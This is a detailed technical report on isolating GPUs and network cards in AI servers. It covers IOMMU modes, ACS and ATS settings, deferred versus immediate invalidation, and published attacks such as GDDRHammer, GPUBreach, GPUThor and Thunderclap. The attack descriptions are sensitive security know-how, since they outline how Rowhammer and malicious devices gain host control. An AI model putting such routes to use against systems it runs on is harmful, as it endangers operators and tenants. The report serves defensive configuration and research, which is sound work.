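Access Control Services (ACS) settings in each PCIe port control this routing. Request redirection, the most important one here, makes a port send a device's requests up towards the processor even when the target is a neighbouring device. Completion redirection does the same for replies. Upstream forwarding makes a higher port pass redirected traffic on to the processor instead of turning it back. Source validation makes a port reject a request whose requester ID does not belong to the devices below it.

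Without redirection, two devices under one switch can read and write each other's memory, and the IOMMU never receives the requests. If a hypervisor gave those devices to different tenants, each tenant's device could access the other's memory. Linux therefore puts devices into IOMMU groups, the smallest sets of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from everything else, and assigns whole groups to virtual machines. If a switch has no working redirection, the devices below it share a group. Devices also share a group if the IOMMU cannot tell them apart, for instance because an older bridge replaces their requester IDs with its own.

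When Linux finds an IOMMU, it turns on redirection in the ports that support it, and it forms the groups as it discovers the devices. If a script later clears the ACS settings, the groups don't change, so Linux still treats the devices as isolated. An administrator could then assign them to two tenants even though they can reach each other. Linux also has a start-up option that turns off redirection at ports the administrator names. This option takes effect before the kernel forms the groups, so the groups match the hardware.

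### Vendor guidance for bare-metal servers

For bare-metal servers, where the operating system runs without a hypervisor, NVIDIA gives its advice in *GPU troubleshooting*, part of the guide to NCCL, the library that most AI software uses to exchange data between NVIDIA GPUs. The guide warns that the IOMMU can redirect all direct PCI traffic to the root complex, "causing a significant performance reduction or even a hang". If PCI switches have ACS enabled, the guide says, "it needs to be disabled".

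For some systems, NVIDIA suggests doing this in the BIOS by turning off I/O virtualisation or VT-d. This works at least partly because Linux no longer finds an IOMMU and so doesn't turn on redirection. But it also removes every limit on what devices can reach in host memory. The guide's other method, for Broadcom's PLX switches, is to clear the ACS settings from the operating system after each reboot. This leaves the IOMMU on, so it is the better choice wherever it works.

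AMD recommends passthrough mode for its Instinct data-centre accelerators, citing compatibility with other vendors' drivers and support for processors with many cores. It describes turning the IOMMU off as "not recommended" and reserves that setting for older Linux systems that cannot otherwise support direct traffic. For Radeon GPUs that need direct traffic, AMD recommends translated mode, which shows that translation and direct traffic can work together.

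AMD also favors passthrough in its software. RCCL, its counterpart to NCCL, prints a warning if the kernel's boot options don't include passthrough mode, according to AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues*. The guide describes ACS as a security feature that routes traffic through the root complex as a checkpoint, but treats disabling it on every device as standard practice on bare metal. AMD warns that a BIOS option for disabling ACS often covers only some of the devices, so a server may unintentionally be left with ACS enabled on the others.

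Both companies provide commands that clear all the ACS settings at once, including source validation. Source validation doesn't redirect traffic, so clearing it doesn't shorten the path. It matters most if the administrator keeps some devices in translated mode, because without source validation a compromised device could use another device's permissions. Neither company quantifies the slowdown from redirection in these guides, so an operator should measure both configurations to weigh the speed gained against the isolation lost.

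This guidance suits a server whose users all trust each other and are prepared to trust every device in it, not one shared by several tenants. The label "bare metal" can mislead, because an operator can run containers for many customers on one bare-metal host. Containers are isolated programs that share the host's kernel and depend on the host's IOMMU mode. If the GPU can reach all of the host's memory, a flaw that lets one customer control the GPU can expose every other customer.

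### ATS and the trust it places in a device

Address Translation Services (ATS) can restore the direct path while the IOMMU stays in translated mode. The device obtains translations in advance:

1. The device asks the IOMMU to translate an address.
2. The IOMMU walks the page tables and returns the physical address with its permissions. The device stores the answer in its own cache.
3. The device sends a read or write to the physical address and marks the request as already translated.
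4. If the address belongs to a neighbouring device, the switch can deliver the request directly. Otherwise, the request goes up to the processor, where the IOMMU normally lets it through without translating it again.

The weakness is in step 3, where the device itself marks the request as translated. Compromised firmware could put that mark on a request for any physical address. Turning on ATS for the network card therefore adds the card's hardware and firmware to the trusted computing base. The device must also delete stored translations when the operating system withdraws access.

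IOMMU architectures offer several checks against requests falsely marked as already translated. Intel, AMD, Arm and RISC-V all have a setting in each device's table entry that permits or forbids ATS, and the IOMMU can refuse marked requests from a device without permission. On Arm, software can skip this check for speed, but Linux's driver keeps it on. Linux also refuses to enable ATS for devices it classes as untrusted, such as those on external ports. None of these checks limits a device that has permission to use ATS.

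Arm and RISC-V offer a stricter option for virtual machines. The IOMMU gives the device an intermediate address instead of a physical one, then applies the hypervisor's second stage of translation to every marked request. A falsely marked request can then reach only memory that belongs to the same virtual machine. However, the switch generally cannot use an intermediate address to route a request to a neighbouring device, so this option tends to lose the direct path that was the reason for turning on ATS. Arm also defines a table of the physical pages each device may use, and the SMMU can check marked requests against it. *Adding hardware ownership tags as a second check* covers checks of this kind.

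These checks happen in the IOMMU, so they have no effect on marked requests that a switch delivers directly. ACS has two settings for such requests. Translation blocking makes a port reject all of them, while direct translated peer-to-peer lets them skip redirection.

### Settings for virtual machines and Grace Blackwell

Virtual machines need ACS, so NVIDIA rules out disabling it there and recommends enabling ATS on the network adapters for full speed. AMD likewise accepts ACS in virtualised systems if ATS is on. NVIDIA's detailed settings still redirect ordinary requests but let marked requests take the direct path. The hardware does not keep the ACS settings, so the administrator has to apply them on the host at every start. ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's network adapters, and turning it on requires rebooting the host.

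Somebody has to change the default to get these settings. In NVIDIA's sample output, a Broadcom switch supports six of the seven ACS settings and has all six turned off.

NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems combine Arm-based processors with Blackwell GPUs. On those with ConnectX-8 network cards, ACS is required even on bare metal, as NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* explains. The network card has an extra connection, the Data Direct interface, on the same switch as the GPU. Each type of port needs different settings:

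| ACS setting | Virtual machine host | Grace Blackwell: port above the GPU | Grace Blackwell: port above the Data Direct interface | Grace Blackwell: root port above the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | On | On | On | Off |
| Translation blocking | Off | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Request redirection | On | On | Off | On |
| Completion redirection | On | Off | On | On |
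| Upstream forwarding | On | On | On | On |
| Egress control (blocks direct traffic to chosen ports) | Off | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Direct translated peer-to-peer | On | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

In the two middle columns, requests from the network card go straight to the GPU, and the GPU's replies come straight back. Requests that the GPU starts go up to the processor, as do the replies to them. This gives the network card a fast path to the GPU's memory but gives the GPU no such path to the card. The safety of the GPU's memory depends on the card behaving correctly, because the direct traffic bypasses the SMMU.

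Applying the NCCL guide's general advice to these machines would break a required configuration. NVIDIA warns that some older versions of its system software include a package that forces ACS off, and tells administrators to remove that package. NVIDIA's tool for these systems writes the ACS settings into the kernel's boot options, so they persist across reboots.

The virtual machine settings can suit several tenants, but only if the operator trusts the network cards and divides the devices carefully. In NVIDIA's H200 example, each GPU shares a switch with its own InfiniBand network card. If one tenant receives both, the direct path connects only that tenant's devices, but if two tenants receive devices below the same switch, a compromised card could use marked requests to reach the other tenant's device. The Grace Blackwell settings suit one tenant per server because the instructions are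 for bare metal and prioritize tuned direct paths over separation between users.

### What GDDRHammer and GeForge reached

Two Rowhammer attacks published in 2026 show what can happen when the IOMMU does not confine a GPU. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, used this to corrupt the page tables that an NVIDIA RTX A6000 keeps in its own memory. An unprivileged GPU program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory and all of the host's. The attack took 63.2 seconds on average over 100 trials, not counting the time needed to find weak spots in the card's memory.

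*GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) independently achieved the same kind of access from a single flipped bit on an RTX 3060 desktop card and gained full administrator rights on the host. The *GeForge* presentation notes that access to host memory applies without an IOMMU. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that both attacks worked with the IOMMU disabled.

Passthrough mode would not have stopped either attack, because it does not confine the GPU. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that the researchers agree that enabling the IOMMU closes the vulnerability, but that is true only in translated mode. Translated mode still leaves some risk, since the attack in *GPUBreach* took over the host through buffers that the GPU was allowed to use.

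The cards in these experiments are not typical of large AI clusters. Hu and colleagues found bit flips in 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards but in none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation. Most large data-centre accelerators use HBM, a stacked type of memory, and *GPUBreach* noted in May 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found Rowhammer in HBM2, so HBM is not immune in principle. Cloud providers do rent out the A6000, however. The lesson about the IOMMU also does not depend on Rowhammer, because any flaw that gives an attacker control of the GPU's page tables would lead to the same result.

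Error-correcting memory (ECC), the defence that NVIDIA recommended, is no longer sufficient on these cards. Lin and colleagues caused up to 500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GDDRHammer and gained administrator rights on an A6000 with ECC on. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026 to refer to properly configured host IOMMU and DMA isolation, and OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, passed the update on to its members. The new guidance is hard to reconcile with the NCCL guide's suggestion to turn off VT-d.

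### How often the IOMMU is off by default

Press coverage of the attacks presented a disabled IOMMU as normal. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the IOMMU is disabled by default in BIOS settings, but gives no data to support this. Tom's Hardware makes the same claim and attributes the default to compatibility problems. The claim may be true of many motherboards, but it is too broad for AI servers in general.

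AMD, by contrast, states that Linux enables the IOMMU by default. Both statements can be correct because they concern different settings. The firmware has its own IOMMU option, and Linux cannot use the IOMMU if the firmware hides it. If the firmware reports an IOMMU, Linux's AMD IOMMU driver normally starts it, but whether the Intel driver does so also depends on how the distributor built the kernel. Even when the IOMMU is on, the kernel may start in passthrough mode, which a check for "IOMMU enabled" would not reveal.

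It is unclear whether the IOMMU was off by default in the attacks by Hu and colleagues or because somebody turned it off. They used an AMD server processor with Ubuntu 24.04, and their threat model specifies default settings for the GPU but does not mention the IOMMU.

None of this evidence is a survey, so the share of AI servers that run without an IOMMU is unknown. The vendor guidance is better evidence of weak protection than the claims about defaults, because it gives operators a reason to choose passthrough mode or turn the IOMMU off, whatever the factory setting.

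### A choice for each deployment

Translated mode is the right starting point, and an operator should leave it only if a measured slowdown justifies the change. A server that runs models with little traffic between GPUs and network cards has little reason to switch. The ResNet50 result suggests that the slowdown can be small when computation dominates, though each operator has to confirm this on the actual hardware.

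An organisation that trains its own models on its own cluster may reasonably choose passthrough mode if address translation slows training too much. It then accepts that a compromised GPU or network card can take over the server. It can limit the damage by leaving source validation on and turning off redirection only at the ports between GPUs and network cards. It should not turn the IOMMU off, because passthrough mode is nearly as fast and keeps interrupt remapping.

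When a provider rents out a bare-metal server, the customer controls the operating system and can choose any IOMMU mode, so the provider cannot rely on the IOMMU to protect its interests during the rental. The provider's main task is to restore and check all firmware, including that of the accelerators and network cards, before the next customer arrives.

| Deployment | IOMMU mode | ACS and ATS | Main remaining risk |
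|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server with little GPU-to-network traffic | Translated | Redirection on, ATS off | Flaws in the driver |
| One organisation's training cluster | Translated if fast enough, otherwise passthrough | Redirection off only where GPUs and network cards need it, source validation on | In passthrough mode, any compromised device controls the host |
| Bare-metal server rented to one customer at a time | The customer decides | The customer decides | Altered firmware that survives into the next rental |
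| Containers for several tenants on one host | Translated | Redirection on, ATS off | All tenants share the host's kernel and GPU driver |
| Virtual machines for several tenants | Translated, with separate tables for each virtual machine | Redirection on, ATS only on trusted network cards, one tenant per switch | A compromised network card with ATS |
| Grace Blackwell with ConnectX-8, one tenant | Translated if fast enough, otherwise passthrough | NVIDIA's settings for each port | A compromised network card can reach the GPU's memory |

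## Withdrawing a device's access on time

Translated mode limits an accelerator to the buffers its driver has mapped, but many of those mappings are temporary. Once a transfer ends, the operating system reuses the memory, perhaps for another tenant's prompt. If the device can still reach that memory, it can access data nobody meant to share with it, even though the IOMMU is on and every page table is correct.

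### The life of a buffer

1. The driver allocates memory for the buffer.
2. The kernel maps the buffer. It picks a free device address and writes a page table entry that links this address to the memory, with permission to read, write or both.
3. The device uses the buffer. On the first access, the IOMMU walks the page tables and stores the result in its cache, the IOTLB.
4. When the transfer is over, the driver unmaps the buffer and the kernel clears the page table entry.
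5. The kernel tells the IOMMU to delete the cached translation. Engineers call this invalidation, or flushing.
6. The driver frees the memory, and the kernel gives it to another program or device.

The IOMMU checks the IOTLB before it reads any table. In the worked translation earlier, an accelerator wrote to the address 0x80A07123 through entry 7 of the last page table. If entry 7 is cleared while the IOTLB still holds the old translation, the IOMMU does not walk the tables again, and writes to that address still reach the same physical page. Access ends only at step 5, so that step must come before step 6. Under ATS, the translations in the device's own cache must also be invalidated before step 6.

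If the memory is reused before the device loses access, the device may read whatever the new owner stores there. It may also change data that the kernel has already checked, such as a network packet that has passed the firewall.

A driver can also break the sequence by freeing memory without unmapping it. In February 2026, Linux developers added a debugging aid for this mistake among the changes for kernel version 7.0. It checks whether pages that the kernel allocates or frees are still mapped for a device. It can miss cases, and it is off by default because it slows the system.

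### Immediate and deferred invalidation

With immediate invalidation, which Linux calls strict mode, the kernel flushes the cached translation as part of unmapping. The driver cannot go on to free the memory until the flush is complete.

With deferred invalidation, or lazy mode, the Linux kernel clears the page table entry, adds the device address to a queue and lets the driver continue. Later, a single command flushes all the cached translations for that device's domain. The kernel normally gives each processor core a 256-entry queue and sets a 10-millisecond timer, and the flush happens when a queue is full or the timer runs out. Until then, the kernel does not reuse the device address or any page table memory that the unmapping released, but the driver can free the buffer itself at once.

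The 10 ms is a setting, and the real delay can be longer because a busy processor may run the timer's code late. Li notes in a patch for the openEuler version of Linux that this code can run for more than 10 ms, although the slow part comes after the flush. Schnelle (2023) added a second pair of values to the source code, 32,768 places and one second, for certain virtual machines on s390, IBM's mainframe architecture, to match the speed of the older code there.

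Deferral started as an optimisation for Intel's IOMMU. Gross, who wrote the original patch at Intel, reported that it recovered 15 to 20% of the performance lost to the IOMMU in a test with small network packets, and acknowledged that it weakened protection "a bit".

The default now depends on the platform. A copy of the Linux kernel's configuration file from August 2026 has these settings:

| Platform or device | Default invalidation |
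|---|---|
| Intel and AMD servers | Deferred |
| IBM mainframes | Deferred |
| Arm servers | Immediate |
| Devices that Linux classes as untrusted, on any platform | Always immediate, with copied buffers |

An accelerator in an internal slot normally counts as trusted, so on an Intel or AMD server it gets deferred invalidation by default. Administrators can change this with a boot option and, for some devices, while the system is running. Murphy, who set the defaults by processor architecture in 2021, did not extend deferral to other platforms because users who expected stronger isolation might not notice the change.

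Distributors can choose a different default. In 2020, Righi made deferral the default in a version of Ubuntu's kernel for Amazon's cloud, but called the same choice unsuitable for the generic kernel. An administrator therefore has to check which setting the running system uses, even on Arm.

Linux assigns devices to virtual machines through VFIO, which always uses strict mode, according to text proposed for the kernel's documentation in a 2018 discussion of the option for Arm. This covers the host's mappings. If the guest manages its own first stage of translation, the timing at that stage also depends on the guest's kernel.

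### What each mode costs

In *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues (2024) measured the difference at Boston University. They connected two Intel servers with a 200 Gb/s network link and ran 16 transfers in parallel.

| IOMMU setting | Throughput |
|---|---|
| Off | 197.9 Gb/s |
| Translated, deferred invalidation | 197.7 Gb/s |
| Translated, immediate invalidation | 140.4 Gb/s |

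Immediate invalidation reduced throughput by 29%, while translation with deferred invalidation barely reduced it. A single invalidation took an average of 2,548 processor cycles (about 1.1 microseconds) on the Intel machine and 6,968 cycles (about 2.5 microseconds) on an AMD machine. The slowest took 38,010 cycles. At the Intel average, an IOMMU that handles one request at a time can complete about 940,000 invalidations a second, but fast network workloads map and unmap memory millions of times a second.

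Accelerators often move much larger blocks. Copying a 64 MB buffer over a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection takes at least a millisecond, so an invalidation that takes one or two microseconds adds well under 1%. The overhead is larger for programs that use many short-lived buffers, as the LeNet test on the RISC-V system showed. The 29% figure may also be out of date for Intel servers, since the test used Linux 6.4 and Zhang (2024) later changed the Intel driver to send invalidation requests in batches.

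Deferral does not reduce the other main overhead, the page table walks needed when the IOTLB lacks a translation. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* (Farshin, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023) studied this overhead on recent Intel and AMD servers at 200 Gb/s. KTH (2023), the Swedish university where part of the team worked, reports that the loss is up to 20% and that placing the buffers on larger pages can recover it.

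### How much a late flush can expose

A 200 Gb/s link carries 25 GB a second, so a device on that link can transfer at most 250 MB in 10 ms. On a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection, which carries 512 Gb/s in each direction before overhead, the limit is 640 MB. A device would reach these limits only if it spent the whole delay using memory it should no longer have, and the totals count a page again each time the device reads it.

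The size of the IOTLB sets a tighter limit on how much memory is exposed at once. *DEVIOUS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) found that the IOTLB of an Intel Xeon Silver 4316 holds 256 translations of 4 KB pages, covering 1 MB, and, separately, 128 translations of 2 MB pages, covering 256 MB. The larger pages that recover network speed can therefore make a late flush more harmful.

Heavy traffic also shortens the delay, because the queue fills before the timer runs out. If one core unmaps a million buffers a second, its 256-entry queue fills in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a 200 Gb/s link can carry about 6.4 MB in that time. A quieter system is more likely to wait the full 10 ms. Even a small amount of exposed data can matter, because a single 4 KB page can hold an encryption key or a tenant's whole prompt.

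### Small buffers on shared pages

Prompt flushing does not help if the buffer shares its page with other data. A standard Ethernet packet has up to 1,500 bytes of content, but the IOMMU grants access to whole pages. If the kernel puts a 1,500-byte buffer in a 4 KB page, the device can also reach the other 2,596 bytes, which may belong to another device's buffer or to the kernel.

This sub-page problem lasts while the page is mapped, and immediate invalidation only ensures that it ends when the page is unmapped. *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016) identifies page-sized permissions and delayed unmapping as the two reasons ordinary use of the IOMMU is not fully secure.

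### The Boston University demonstration

Rajapaksha and colleagues then tested whether a malicious device could exploit a late flush. They assumed that one internal device, such as a network card or a third-party accelerator, was hostile, and that the processor, the IOMMU and the operating system worked as designed. The test machine, emulated entirely in software with QEMU, ran Linux with deferred invalidation and had a hostile network card and an ordinary disk behind an Intel IOMMU.

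The researchers filled the disk with a recognisable marker and ran network and disk traffic at the same time. When the card reread memory it had recently used legitimately, it consistently found the marker, because the kernel had given the card's old buffers to the disk before flushing the card's translations. Some leaks instead occurred because a network buffer and a disk buffer shared a page.

The result shows that Linux reuses memory quickly enough for the delay to matter, but not how often this would happen on a real server. QEMU's IOTLB holds 1,024 translations, more than the IOTLB in the Xeon that Kim and colleagues examined, so old translations survive longer in the emulator. The researchers left a test on real hardware to future work and noted that a device can keep a translation in a smaller cache by using it regularly.

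The proposed fix adds one bit to each IOTLB entry. When the kernel unmaps a buffer, it writes the device address and the requester ID to a new register in the IOMMU. The IOMMU marks the matching entry as unusable and refuses any later request that would use it. The slower deletion of entries still happens in batches. In tests, the fix stopped every leak caused by deferred deletion, and adding copied buffers stopped the leaks from shared pages.

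| Setting in the emulated system | Throughput |
|---|---|
| Deferred invalidation | 4.73 Gb/s |
| Proposed fix | 3.95 Gb/s |
| Immediate invalidation | 3.51 Gb/s |

The fix was 12.7% faster than immediate invalidation but still about 16% slower than deferral. Those figures come from software that imitates an IOMMU, so the gain on a real chip could be larger or smaller. After the study, Linux kept deferral as the default on Intel and AMD machines, and its settings still offer only immediate or deferred invalidation.

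*DMAAUTH* (2024), another research design, adds a unit to the bus that checks each access, and it protects the addresses that devices use against tampering. The unit enforces byte-level limits and ends access when the mapping is removed, so it addresses both shared pages and late flushes. The researchers built it on an FPGA, but it requires new hardware and software changes.

### Flushes that software never sent

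Immediate invalidation works only if the software flushes whenever necessary. Xen Project's *x86/AMD* (2023), a security advisory for the open-source hypervisor Xen, describes a case where it did not, because AMD's specification gave incorrect guidance for some hardware on when to flush after changing a device's table entry. Without the flush, the device could keep using old translations that led to memory outside its virtual machine.

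The flaw affected every version of Xen that supported device assignment, but only on AMD systems, and only a guest with an assigned device could exploit it. Possible effects included information leaks and privilege escalation. Xen's developers added the missing flush in a patch by Pau Monné, who found the flaw. The patch does not flush translations held in devices, because Xen does not provide security support for ATS.

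A more recent Linux flaw affected shared virtual addressing, in which a device uses the same page tables as a program on the processor. On Intel and AMD processors, those page tables also cover the kernel's memory. When a device requests access to kernel memory, the IOMMU walks the tables and caches the entries it finds before blocking the request.

*CVE-2025-71089*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that Linux did not notify the IOMMU when freeing memory that had held the kernel's page tables. The IOMMU could then read new data in that memory as page table entries, and an attacker who controlled the data might direct a device to any physical address. The entry lists affected Linux versions from 5.2 onwards. The first fix, included in 6.18.4 and in updates to several older series, turned off shared virtual addressing on the affected processors.

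A later fix restored the feature and made the kernel flush the IOMMU's caches before reusing such memory. NVD's *CVE-2025-71202 Detail* (2026) notes that the flaw remains in a very rare case, when an administrator removes certain memory from a running system, but ordinary users cannot trigger this. Ordinary users could trigger the main flaw, which Red Hat's *CVE-2025-71202* warns could crash the kernel or let an attacker alter its memory. An operator who turned the feature off as a precaution should confirm that the kernel has the later fix before turning it back on.

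### What devices reveal by sharing a cache

The IOTLB can leak information even if every mapping is right and every flush is on time. Devices that belong to different tenants can share one IOTLB, and a request takes longer if another device's activity has evicted its translation. Tiemann, Weissman and colleagues identified this leak using an FPGA in *IOTLB-SC* (2022), and Kim and colleagues later showed that an attacker can also use a GPU or a network card.

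In one experiment, an attacker inferred the timing of keystrokes in another virtual machine without reading any of its memory. In another, the attacker identified which of 100 websites a victim was visiting with 98.9% accuracy, and which of 300 with 86.8%. These results depended on training for a particular GPU model and browser version, and traffic from other devices made the signal less clear. The experiments did not target AI models, though an accelerator's transfers leave traces in the same cache.

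Sharing also affects speed. Costa and colleagues traced the delays on their Arm board to small transfers whose translations were missing from the cache. The part of the cache closest to the devices held only 64 translations, and transfers that found theirs there had almost no extra delay. The board was an embedded system with an older type of SMMU, so their figure of 1.79 is not an estimate for AI servers. They expect similar effects in other IOMMUs, which also use shared caches.

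### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | Access after unmapping | 29% of throughput in the 200 Gb/s network test, much less for large transfers |
| Copied buffers | Access to other data on the page | Processor time and extra memory |
| Buffers that fill whole pages | Access to other data on the page | Unused memory, such as 2,596 bytes for each 1,500-byte packet |
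| Long-lived mappings | Reuse of memory before a flush | Memory stays reserved, and the device can reach it at any time |
| Partitioned IOTLB | Timing leaks and slowdowns between tenants | More missing translations, and new hardware |

Immediate invalidation is a sensible setting for accelerators on Intel and AMD servers, because their large transfers keep the overhead per byte low. The choice is harder for network cards, which in an AI server are often as exposed as the accelerators but unmap buffers far more often. The operator should measure the performance loss from immediate invalidation with the actual workload before accepting deferred invalidation.

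Linux's bounce buffers keep unrelated data off the pages a device can reach. The kernel copies data between these pages and the program's memory. In the Boston University network test, adding bounce buffers to immediate invalidation reduced throughput from 71% to 67% of the level measured with deferred invalidation. Copying suits small packets better than model weights, for which a driver can allocate whole pages and avoid the copy.

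Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir combined copying with long-lived mappings. In their design, a device can reach only a fixed set of buffers that the kernel never unmaps, so no flush can be late and no unrelated data shares the pages. Rajapaksha and colleagues object that the overhead of copying and extra memory becomes too high as links get faster. A driver can also keep long-lived mappings without copying, but the device can then change a buffer's contents while the processor is using them. *Guarding the driver against data from a device that stays within bounds* covers this problem.

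To counter timing leaks, Kim and colleagues proposed reserving part of the IOTLB for each tenant, but the closest existing design they found was an Intel patent. They also built a detector that monitors the IOTLB's performance counters, with an overhead below 5%. *ShareMMU*, a 2026 design for mutually untrusted accelerators, has a variant that resists these leaks but reduces performance by about 2.8%. A simpler option on existing large servers, which have several IOMMUs, is to assign tenants devices behind different IOMMUs so that they do not share an IOTLB.

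## Guarding the driver against data from a device that stays within bounds

The IOMMU checks where a device writes and whether it has permission to write there, but not the content of the write. Even if the IOMMU is translating, every mapping is correct and the kernel flushes old translations immediately, a device can still write any data into the buffers it is allowed to use, and the driver then reads that data.

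Most of the data a device writes within its bounds cannot harm the kernel. If a GPU returns a wrong result, the user gets a wrong answer, but the kernel only passes the bytes along. The danger comes from control data, the small records that a device and its driver use to coordinate their work, such as the length of a message or the next free place in a queue. The driver uses these values to decide how much to copy and where to put it, so a false length can make the driver write outside a buffer. The IOMMU does not stop that write, because the driver runs on the processor with the kernel's privileges and the IOMMU does not restrict the processor.

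Operating systems have the same problem with ordinary programs. The processor's memory management unit keeps a program out of the kernel's memory, but the program can still pass harmful values to the kernel through system calls, the requests programs make for its services. Kernel developers have spent decades hardening system calls against hostile input. Device drivers have received much less hardening, and most of their authors assumed that the hardware was trustworthy.

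### Thunderclap

In *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues tested operating systems against a malicious device that also does its normal job. Most earlier attack devices only sent memory requests, which even basic IOMMU protection blocks. The team instead ran a software model of an Intel network card on an FPGA board. The board carried network traffic and responded to the driver as a real card would, so the operating system gave it buffers with valid mappings. The researchers connected the board to nine laptops, desktops and servers through PCIe slots or Thunderbolt ports.

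| System examined | Use of the IOMMU | What the device could do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and 10 Pro | None | Read and write all memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Optional, to protect a separate secure container | Read and write almost all memory outside the container |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On by default, one set of tables for all devices | Read private network traffic and, before version 10.12.4, gain full administrator rights |
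| FreeBSD 11 and TrueOS 10.3, which is based on FreeBSD | Off by default, separate tables for each device | Take control of what the kernel executed (shown on TrueOS) |
| Linux (Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1) | Off by default, separate tables for each device | Read kernel data and private traffic, and reach all memory where the machine supported ATS |

The researchers enabled the IOMMU wherever the operating system supported it, so the FreeBSD and Linux results come from systems with active protection.

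Several of these failures were about which addresses the card could reach. Most Windows versions had no protection at all, and the private traffic leaked because the mappings covered more memory than the card needed. The FreeBSD result is the clearest example of a problem with the data itself. Each device had its own tables, and the card wrote only to network buffers it was allowed to change. But the kernel also kept control information in those buffers, including the address of code it would run later, and used that address without checking it. Linux kept such addresses on separate pages that the card could not reach, so this attack did not work there. The researchers could not tell whether Linux's developers had intended this.

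A malicious device can also select which driver it attacks, because the operating system loads a driver for whatever model the device reports. Hardening the GPU driver therefore does not protect a server from a device that reports itself as an old network card. Removing drivers for hardware the server does not contain would reduce this risk.

Markettos and colleagues began telling vendors in 2016, and the responses varied:

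- Apple scrambled the exposed code addresses in macOS 10.12.4 and moved related settings out of the device's reach. A malicious device could still crash the kernel.
- Microsoft introduced Kernel DMA Protection with version 1803 of Windows 10. It covered only Thunderbolt devices, and older computers needed a firmware update from their manufacturer.
- Linux's security team accepted that such attacks were within its threat model. Intel contributed changes that turned the IOMMU on for Thunderbolt ports and disabled ATS.
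- The FreeBSD Project said that malicious devices were outside the threat model for its security response, but it asked for the paper so that it could review the attacks.

Microsoft's and Intel's changes concentrated on external ports, so they did little for an accelerator in an internal slot.

### GPUBreach

*GPUBreach* describes an attack that needed no malicious hardware. A program without administrator rights used Rowhammer to corrupt the page tables in an RTX A6000's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge also did this, but in *GPUBreach* the host's IOMMU was on. The IOMMU correctly confined the GPU to the buffers that NVIDIA's driver had mapped, yet the researchers still gained full administrator rights on the host.

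The driver and the GPU use these buffers to exchange messages and fault reports. Only the GPU's management processor and its memory management unit are supposed to write certain records there, so the driver used numbers from those records as copy sizes, loop limits and array indexes without checking that they were in range. But the IOMMU gave the whole GPU access to the buffers, so it could not separate the GPU's privileged parts from a user's program. False values then made the driver corrupt kernel memory that the GPU could not reach directly.

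The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used such data unchecked. Some of the missing checks were in the source code for debugging but not in the release version that customers run. In The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach attack enables full CPU* (2026), Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, attributes the host takeover to memory-safety bugs in the driver. NVIDIA can fix the driver for cards it has already sold, but it cannot replace their memory chips.

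The researchers ran their main tests on driver version 580.95.05 and confirmed that the attack on the host worked across versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The attack does not depend on the GPU model. The researchers also reproduced it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but they simulated the bit flips because they observed no real ones on those cards. The attack assumes that the attacker can learn the kernel's memory layout by other means.

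| Setting | Attack when the setting is off | Attack when the setting is on |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory (ECC) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between host and GPU automatically | Does not apply | Applies |
| IOMMU | Applies | Applies |
| Multi-Process Service, which runs several programs on a GPU at once | Applies | Applies |
| Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a GPU into hardware partitions | Applies | Unknown |
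| Confidential computing | Applies | Unknown |

The entries for unified virtual memory follow the text of *GPUBreach*, which says the attack requires this feature. The paper's own table reverses the two entries. Most shared GPU environments offer the feature, though some NVIDIA virtual GPU configurations disable it.

The attacker can cause serious harm without reaching the host. In experiments, an attacker with control of only the GPU's memory recovered another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The attacker also changed one instruction in a shared software library, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

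The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. In April 2026, OSG advised its members to avoid sharing GPUs between tenants and to keep drivers current, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed a patch.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

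ECC stopped GPUBreach, but many owners leave it off. On cards with GDDR memory, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

ECC does not remove the threat, because GPUThor, the attack by Lin and colleagues, can flip more bits than ECC can correct. On these cards, ECC can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error, and the card then "corrects" the data to another wrong value and continues. The researchers attacked four banks of an A6000's memory with ECC on, causing 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct and one three-bit error that it handled wrongly.

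That one silent error was enough to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on, using the GPUBreach route through the driver. Finding a suitable error took about four days, and gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes. The researchers also took over the host using a detected error, but only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU stops too soon after detecting such an error to apply the longer driver attack directly. The IOMMU was therefore still useful against detected errors.

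Detected errors can also make a shared machine unavailable, because each one forces a GPU reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour. They estimate that a cloud server under continuous attack would be down for about 5.5 hours a day.

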